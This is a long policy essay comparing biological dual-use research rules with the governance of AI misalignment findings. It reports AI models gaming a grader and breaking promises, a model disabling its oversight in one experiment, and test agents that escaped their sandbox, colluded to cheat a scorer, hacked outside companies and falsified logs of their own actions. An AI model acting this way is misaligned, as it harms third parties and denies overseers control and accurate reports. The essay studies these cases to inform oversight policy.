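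The White House memorandum of October 2024 was an early sign of this difference. It mentioned accidents as well as misuse, and it told the AI Safety Institute to test whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior". But the classified testing programs it assigned to security agencies covered cyber, nuclear, chemical and biological threats, not autonomy. The institute was to warn a developer if officials found that a model's capabilities "could be used to harm public safety significantly". The phrase "be used" suggests a user, so it only loosely covers a model that lies on its own.

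Newer rules might not cover the o3 result either. California's law on advanced AI requires developers to report some cases of a model deceiving them, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes a clause that excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. The test in which o3 broke its promise was probably such a test. OpenAI published a shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), which recommends auditing models for reward-seeking during training. The paper's own appeal is addressed to AI companies and researchers, not to governments.

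No official is known to have explained why misuse and misalignment findings were treated so differently, so any explanation has to be inferred from the wording of policies and the order of events.

### A harm without "others"

The NSABB definition of DURC depends on misuse "by others". In the o3 study, honest researchers produced new knowledge, but harm can follow without anyone misapplying it, because the model breaks its promise whether or not anyone reads the paper. A DURC reviewer would ask whether publication might give a malicious reader a dangerous new ability, probably decide that it would not, and approve the paper. That would complete the review, even though nobody had addressed the model's behavior.

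A reader might use the study's methods to build a deceptive model on purpose. A reviewer could reasonably consider this risk of misuse, but it differs from the danger the researchers reported.

DURC policy's remedies also suit misalignment findings poorly. Measures such as redaction and classification limit who learns the details, but other AI developers need the details of the o3 study to check their own models. Keeping those details secret would leave everyone less safe.

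The H5N1 papers combined a recipe for an airborne virus with a warning that wild H5N1 might adapt by itself. DURC policy dealt only with the recipe. Health officials already monitored wild flu viruses, though imperfectly, so they had a system for acting on the warning.

A misalignment finding is almost entirely a warning. For misalignment, the nearest equivalent to flu surveillance would be monitoring how AI models behave in ordinary use. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports that nobody monitors all models this way for "scheming", which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals.

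The words "by others" explain why DURC policy could not cover misalignment, but officials could have written a separate policy for it. They did not require a malicious third party in the P3CO guidance, the July 2026 policy or the part of President Biden's 2023 order on models that evade human control.

### A twenty-year start

By the time AI developers reported their first worrying biological results, US officials had been working on the misuse of biology for two decades. They already knew that pathogens kill people, so nobody needed an AI experiment to take the danger seriously. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, cites the escape of anthrax from a Soviet laboratory in 1979, which killed 68 people within six weeks.

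Computer scientists had known for years that AI systems can learn the wrong lesson. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing system that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, and a medical system that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of looking for signs of pneumonia. These looked like ordinary engineering faults. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, experiments on scheming caused wide concern only in 2024 and 2025. Sidhu and colleagues note that in 2024 the OECD still called "AI incident" an "emerging term".

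Biology's head start was more in people and habits than in law. The Congressional Research Service finds no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties beyond the Select Agent Program. Biology also took eight years to get from the Fink report to its first binding DURC policy. If misalignment policy took as long, counting from the 2024 experiments, it would arrive in 2032.

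### The ferret

Nobody could ethically test whether an altered flu virus spreads between people, so biologists tested it in ferrets, an accepted stand-in. The NSABB split over what Fouchier's results meant, but neither side challenged the use of ferrets in its written reasons.

Researchers have no such agreement about misalignment. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare experiments on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The comparison matters for policy because these critics work for the British government's AI Security Institute. The ape research began with anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee named Washoe who signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Funding for the field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and its trainers and found that the trainers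 had been prompting the signs without realizing it.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and no clear theory of what would count as evidence. In one widely cited experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then gave it a chance to disable its oversight system. A model that does so may be following an extreme instruction rather than pursuing a hidden aim. The critics don't dismiss the danger, but they think existing methods are too weak to support strong claims either way.

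The o3 study addresses part of this criticism. The researchers predicted that reinforcement learning would increase reward-seeking, compared early and late versions of one model, and included pairings that did not involve the grader. But the study does not solve two other problems that Shaffer Shane and colleagues list: artificial tests may not resemble real use, and they can't show how often the behavior happens outside the laboratory.

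Shaffer Shane's group tried to fill that gap by searching conversations with AI systems that people had posted on X. From more than 183,000 transcripts, they identified 698 scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. None was catastrophic, but some did harm, such as the loss of important files. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, which suggests that growing interest does not explain the whole increase. But people were probably also giving AI systems more work, which would produce more incidents even if the models behaved no worse.

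AI researchers have borrowed the biologists' term "model organism" for a model trained to have a known fault. Højmark and colleagues used such models to check their measure, much as a flu researcher might use a ferret. They concede that the training may have created only surface habits, unlike a preference that develops over a long training run. An AI model may also behave differently when it detects an experiment, a problem flu researchers never had with ferrets. When the researchers put a grader's preference directly into the instructions for GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, it treated the conflict with the user's wishes as a test and did what the user wanted. This is partly why they planted the information through training instead.

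Biology's measures also have serious problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarizes a meeting of more than 50 experts from government, industry and universities. They found uplift hard to measure because success in a laboratory depends on materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. One participant complained that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022. Biologists still had the advantage of broadly agreeing on what to measure, and a rough measure was sometimes enough to prompt action. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own uplift trials were a factor in its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, although studies of this kind often had only eight to ten participants.

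### Who paid and who inspected

NIH had funded both H5N1 studies. NSABB noted that the work also fell under the Select Agent Program, which involved periodic inspections and security reviews by federal agencies. When the dispute began, officials knew who the researchers were and had some influence over them through their grants, although neither the funding nor the oversight had alerted officials to the problem earlier.

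OpenAI trained o3 privately, and no federal inspector has a general right to examine its unfinished models. Apollo's researchers studied unfinished versions of o3 as OpenAI's partners, and an OpenAI employee did most of the training for the study. If the company had chosen not to investigate, or not to publish, outsiders would have had no obvious way to find out.

This is equally true of biological findings, however, since OpenAI also decides how to test its models for help with weapons. Federal funding therefore can't directly explain why officials treated two findings about privately built models differently. It did have an indirect effect, because decades of grants and inspections left the government with virologists and weapons specialists who could judge a claim about uplift. Fewer officials could judge a claim about reward-seeking, although Britain's institute employs scientists who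 study the subject.

### Why not use the rules for accidents?

Officials could have started from the rules that several industries have for unintended failures, rather than from rules about misuse. Those rules seem to suit misalignment much better than DURC policy does, because investigators can ask why a system failed without having to find a culprit. The table draws mainly on Ortega's account, and its last column gives hypothetical AI versions of the rules.

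| Existing rules | What they provide | A possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Reports within 1 to 24 hours, including faults in backup systems that caused no harm | Reports of failures in the systems that monitor a model |
| Aviation | Immediate reports of accidents and some malfunctions; an investigating board separate from the regulator | Independent investigators with access to models and records |
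| Laboratory biosafety | A report to NIH within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment | A report if a model gets out of its test environment |
| Select Agent Program | Inspections without warning | Inspections of AI developers |
| Cybersecurity | A shared public list of known software flaws | A shared list of known faults in models |

People did propose using these rules. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) describes the AI Incident Database, a public archive modeled partly on aviation's records and partly on the list of software flaws. The paper reports that aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and credits much of the improvement to the systematic study of past failures. But *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) observes that AI databases lack aviation's expert investigators, so they mostly collect what others have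 reported.

Ortega, who works at Apollo Research, went further. He proposed that developers write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model, arguing that it does not pose an unacceptable risk of a major cyberattack, a biological weapon or loss of control. Any event that weakens a claim in that document would count as an incident. The developer would have 24 hours to report it, and a government agency could then investigate and order changes at every relevant developer. Ortega defends each step by pointing to an existing rule. For example, an American nuclear plant reported in 2024 that a secondary containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested an imminent meltdown.

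Ortega presents life sciences DURC as one of his models, but the biological rules he copies are NIH's requirements for reporting escaped organisms and the Select Agent Program's inspections. Those rules address accidents and security, predate DURC policy, and do not depend on its definition. His proposal is therefore good evidence that biology had rules useful for misalignment, though they were not part of DURC policy.

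The o3 result would fit this scheme reasonably well. If a company had claimed that its model stays honest whether or not anyone is grading it, a gap of 78 points would weaken that claim, and the company would have to report it even though nobody had been hurt. But the proposal covers models after public release, and these versions were never released. Ortega also admits that companies would have a reason to make as few claims as possible. Although his plan covers loss of control, his worked example is one of misuse, in which a criminal uses an AI system to trick employees of an electricity company.

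Others have suggested borrowing more narrowly from other fields. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such ideas, describes Wasil's proposal for "affirmative safety", a principle from nuclear regulation that requires developers to show that certain risks are below a set limit. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses Chatzipanagiotis's argument that European rules on AI incidents should follow aviation by separating reports from legal liability and setting up independent investigators.

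Governments and companies did adopt parts of these systems. Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels loosely on laboratory biosafety levels, and some state laws now require incident reports. Copying the full systems would have been much harder.

One reason is that most incident rules apply only after something has gone wrong. Sidhu and colleagues show that the European Union's definition of a serious AI incident depends mainly on harm that has already happened, whereas the o3 finding is a tendency that researchers measured in a test. Nuclear and aviation rules cover this kind of problem by including near misses and faulty parts, but no widely adopted system does so for AI.

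Engineers also know what a reactor or aircraft is supposed to do, so they can list the pumps, valves and engines whose failure requires a report. According to the paper on the AI Incident Database, aviation accidents share a well-defined setting, whereas people can use AI almost anywhere. A regulator would struggle to list the parts of a language model that keep it honest, because researchers can't yet identify them reliably. Unlike a faulty valve, a reward-seeking model might also perform better because an inspector is watching.

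The older systems also depend on legal powers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can investigate a plant and change its safety rules, and aviation investigators can visit a crash site, read the records and interview staff. Congress had to create those powers and has not done so for AI, so an agency that copied the reporting forms would still have had to rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily. *Beyond Training* cites a similar judgment by Vermeer, who found that past rules for nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering each offer partial lessons for AI, but none is a complete template.

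These difficulties explain why nobody could adopt an accident system whole, but not why officials made so little use of the parts that would transfer easily, such as a deadline for reports or a team of independent investigators. Both had been publicly proposed by 2025.

### Weaker and later evidence

A simpler explanation is that officials responded to the evidence they had. In March 2025, Ortega himself described loss of control as the more speculative of the threats he discussed. Four months later, Summerfield and colleagues found the research on scheming too weak to settle the question. The o3 study appeared in July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. An official who wrote rules in 2023 or 2024 knew of neither the study nor the break-in, and could reasonably have put biological weapons first.

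This probably accounts for part of the difference, but the evidence on biology was also thin at the time. Officials assigned the problem to several departments and planned classified tests well before anyone had published a large laboratory trial with novices. They were willing to act on weak evidence about AI when the danger was one they already knew.

If late evidence was the main obstacle to a template, we would expect officials to start giving misalignment findings a name, a test and an office fairly soon after the results of 2026. If the lack of shared terms and specialist staff mattered more, policy would lag even with better studies, until someone built the institutions to handle them.

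## Where do misalignment findings go now, and could they get a template of their own?

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents, and nobody had told them to attack another company. The break-in gave officials a real event outside a laboratory with an outside company as the victim, which earlier misalignment findings had not. By then, California had begun requiring developers to report some AI incidents.

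### The break-in and who dealt with it

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It meant to confine them to a "sandbox", a computing environment cut off from the internet. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the models got out, and that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had broken into accounts at four online services in all.

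The agents were trying to pass their test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas Hugging Face had thought they were looking for the answers. Some of their tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, mostly about how to cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. This looks much like the reward-seeking researchers had measured in o3, but on a far larger scale.

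Cybersecurity specialists responded first. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company contacted law enforcement and the affected organizations, and hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. Procedures for handling computer intrusions work whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI model. They help a company fix the vulnerability and warn the victims, but they were not written to explain why a model tried to exploit it.

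METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took up that question. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates to investigate and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR said any important removals were marked in the text. METR also admitted that its researchers worried while writing that they might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. It calls the exercise "an excellent precedent" for investigating misalignment incidents, and it may be one, but other companies could decline to follow it.

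State attorneys general have pursued OpenAI on their own initiative. On August 3, a coalition of 15 states demanded more openness from the company, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama then issued a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced later that month. California sued on November 16, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance, claims much older than any AI law. In its complaint, California says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

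Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state also alleges OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. It also said it had created a framework for disclosing misalignment. California wants a court order to stop the alleged practices and penalties of $2,500 per violation. An order could force OpenAI to change how it tests models, but it would not bind other developers.

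### A comparison with 2012 and 2014

The H5N1 dispute produced the first binding DURC policy about six months after Fouchier announced his result. Six months from July 2026 is January 2027, so it is too early to say that the break-in has failed to produce a policy. Senator Bernie Sanders already referred to the attack when he announced a bill against superintelligent AI in early September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

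But officials had an easier job in 2012 because they could attach the DURC rules to federal grants without waiting for Congress, whereas no federal grant pays for OpenAI's tests. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that Congress has done little to restrain the AI industry and that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

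The laboratory accidents of 2014 may be a closer precedent for the break-in than the H5N1 experiments, because both the accidents and the break-in were failures of containment. The H5N1 experiments worked as planned, and the argument was over publishing them. The accidents led to a funding pause within about four months, although nobody is known to have fallen ill. The break-in reached an outside company, which found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, but officials had no grants to suspend.

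### Three state laws with one definition

The clearest legal procedure for AI incidents comes from the states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, finds "the same core regulatory template" in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They require developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". An archived copy of the California statute, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

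- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

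The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The laws therefore rank loss of control alongside biological weapons.

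| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | In stages from January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same | The same |
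| Who receives the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
| Is loss of control named? | Yes, if it causes death or bodily injury | The same | The same |

The New York entries follow the New York State Senate's (2026) text of the bill that the governor signed in March 2026. The Illinois definition comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version that predates the final law. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms that the signed law includes the 72-hour deadline and both recipients.

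California's definition was once broader, but amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis. This fits a pattern that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

#### Did the break-in have to be reported?

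SB 53 is less clear than KQED's reporting suggests about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. KQED reported that the company did not, because the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

The first three kinds of incident seem to be ruled out. Nobody was hurt, and although the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, the damage was apparently far below the law's threshold. But the fourth kind does not require harm. Its exclusion covers only a test designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. METR found that agents researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records it evaluated contained some successful falsification.

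OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not the people monitoring them. It could add that the falsification was small in scale, as METR confirms, and did not materially increase the risk of catastrophe. Both arguments are reasonable, and no court is known to have considered them. In practice, the developer is the first to decide whether an event meets the definition, much as a scientist was on a DURC form.

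Here is how the definition would probably apply to some other cases:

| Case | Reportable as a critical safety incident? |
|---|---|
| A trial shows that a chatbot helps beginners with dangerous biology | No, because no harm has occurred |
| A model breaks a promise in a test designed to see whether it will lie | No, because of the exclusion for tests |
| A model secretly disables its monitoring during ordinary work at the company | Yes, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
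| A model escapes its developer's control and someone is injured as a result | Yes |

These laws have a better procedure for misalignment findings than for biological ones in one narrow respect. Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that a developer may have to report before any harm occurs. A finding about biological weapons becomes a reportable incident only after someone has been hurt, or after someone has stolen or tampered with a model and injury follows.

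A second channel may matter more for ordinary findings. All three laws require the largest developers to send officials regular summaries, usually every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Their published safety plans must also cover the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. A developer that found growing reward-seeking in an unfinished model might have to mention it in a summary, even without an incident. But the company decides how to assess the risk and has to send only a summary of its assessment.

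The public will see little of this, because incident reports are exempt from public records laws and California's first annual report, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymized totals. DURC reviews had the same weakness. California also requires an annual review of whether its definitions of a "frontier model" and of the companies covered are out of date, but that review does not include the definition of an incident.

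A 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further. It counts "scheming behavior", such as deceiving human operators or hiding capabilities, as an adverse incident in its own right, according to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2938*.

### Loss of control in two companies' frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026, describes how the company plans to comply with SB 53 and European rules. It lists loss of control alongside cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Loss of control and weapons each have three tiers of increasing danger.

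The middle tier is defined more precisely for weapons than for loss of control. A model reaches the middle tier for weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the middle tier for loss of control if it roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by people or systems that monitor its written reasoning. This second definition has no comparison group and no numerical threshold for "reliably". OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except those for AI that improves itself.

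The tiers also mostly measure what a model can do. Reward-seeking like that found in o3 could increase without a model getting better at hiding. One of the framework's examples, a model that finds and exploits gaps in monitoring when it has a reason to, is closer to what the July agents did. But the model chiefly responsible for the break-in was an internal prototype, and the framework applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, with some provision for internal ones that circumvent oversight.

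A month later, Anthropic (2026) published a proposal for governments, mainly the US federal government. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of research that could worsen the other three. Developers would have to test for each, publish summaries of the results and hire an independent evaluator. One option would let a government agency bar a company from releasing further models if the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe in any category. Under that option, misalignment findings would have the same legal consequences as biological ones, which neither DURC policy nor any of the state laws provides.

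The proposal's definition of an incident is more cautious. Anthropic would go further than SB 53 by requiring companies to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, but it keeps California's condition that loss of control must cause death or bodily injury. A company would therefore have 15 days to report that a thief had copied its model. But if the model escaped by itself and did no physical harm, the company might have nothing to report unless the escape involved unauthorized copying of its weights or deception of the fourth kind. The second half of the proposal, on preparing society for attacks, focuses on biological and cyber threats, where governments can buy familiar things such as stockpiles and disease surveillance.

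The lack of agreed tests could undermine any of these plans. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticizes a separate policy blueprint from OpenAI because there is no agreed way to evaluate loss of control or even help with weapons. It also compares "critical safety incident" with a term in a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks, whose definition officials still had not settled four years later. California avoided such a delay by putting its definition in the statute, but left companies to work out what "materially increased" means.

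### A ban based on traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders introduced with Representative Greg Casar, would be a much stronger policy on misalignment than any of these. It would create a cabinet-level department for AI and pause the most advanced AI development until the department had written rules. It would also permanently ban superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. President Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model had a similar clause about easy modification.

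The ban would extend to "precursor" traits, which are dangerous abilities that might lead to superintelligence. According to the sponsors' summary, dangerous capabilities include subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorized cyberattacks, and the department would supervise their removal. MeriTalk reports that the bill would prohibit systems that can subvert a shutdown command.

Like DURC's list of experiments, the traits are meant to identify danger before anyone has been harmed. But a match with the DURC list led only to a closer review, after which most projects could go ahead with precautions. The bill would treat a trait as grounds for prohibition, which makes it more like the July 2026 ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research.

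The DURC list also described changes that an experiment might cause, so a reviewer could ask, for example, whether a virus would become easier to transmit. AI traits have no baseline for this kind of comparison. If a model resists shutdown once in a thousand trials, under instructions that encourage resistance, someone has to decide whether the model has the trait at all.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The break-in supports this factual claim, since OpenAI's agents carried out an unauthorized cyberattack. The sponsors could reply that this is why they want a pause. But a broad test matters more when the penalty is severe. Scientists who broke the DURC rules risked their funding, whereas people who violated this ban could face up to 20 years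 in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

Removing a trait may also be harder than the bill implies. Biologists can destroy a vial of virus, but a department might struggle to confirm that a developer had removed a model's tendency to deceive.

Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

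### Training misaligned models on purpose

Researchers who study misalignment sometimes create it, as Højmark and colleagues did to check their measure of reward-seeking. Some people liken this to gain-of-function research, because in both cases scientists give something a harmful property to study it. If the comparison holds, someone should perhaps review these experiments before they start.

DURC procedures would suit such work better than they suit most AI development, because a scientist who plans to train a model to lie can write that on a form before starting. The scientist can also choose precautions in advance, such as keeping the model off the internet, deleting it afterwards, or using a small or outdated one, much as Kawaoka used a milder virus. A reviewer could ask, as the P3CO panel did, whether a safer method would answer the same question.

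Misalignment findings could also be misused. If researchers published training data that reliably made a model deceptive while it passed safety tests, someone could use the data to plant a hidden fault in a model that other people rely on. The words "by others" in the DURC definition fit this case well.

The comparison is weaker for accidents. An altered flu virus might spread from a single infected worker, however small the sample, but a small model trained to lie about its code can't do much harm even if it gets out, because it isn't capable of much. A model's danger depends on the combination of a bad tendency, strong abilities and access to real systems, and the gain-of-function label draws attention only to the tendency.

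A rule based on the researcher's purpose would also miss the most worrying cases so far. Reward-seeking in o3 grew during training meant to improve the model's abilities, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test. Nobody had set out to make either model misaligned. Such a rule would have required committee review for the researchers who built the check, but not for the original training run. It might also discourage companies from studying misalignment.

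The benefits of misalignment research are easier to see than those of the H5N1 papers, whose value for surveillance NSABB members disputed. Researchers can use a model with a known fault to test whether a detection method works, which is harder with a model whose aims nobody knows. NIH's 2025 suspensions, which stopped tuberculosis projects along with riskier work, suggest that a loosely worded rule could interrupt a lot of harmless research.

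These objections apply more to a broad rule than to review in general. A narrower rule could apply when a developer gives one of its most capable models tools that might reach external computers, and either runs the model without the usual safeguards or trains it to evade them. Most experiments with small models would be exempt. The rule would have covered the July test because OpenAI had removed the safety filters from models that could hack, even though it meant to keep them in a sandbox. According to Smalley, California also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI deliberately leaves out protections while training and experimenting with its models.

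This review would be closer to laboratory biosafety than to DURC policy, since reviewers would mainly ask whether the sandbox was secure. DURC's questions about misuse would come up later, when researchers wanted to publish training data or release a model. Federal grants could not enforce the security review at private companies, but state law could be a starting point. From 2028, Illinois will require independent auditors to check whether large developers follow their own safety plans, which must cover the risks of using models internally. Lawmakers could also require the plans to cover tests without safeguards.
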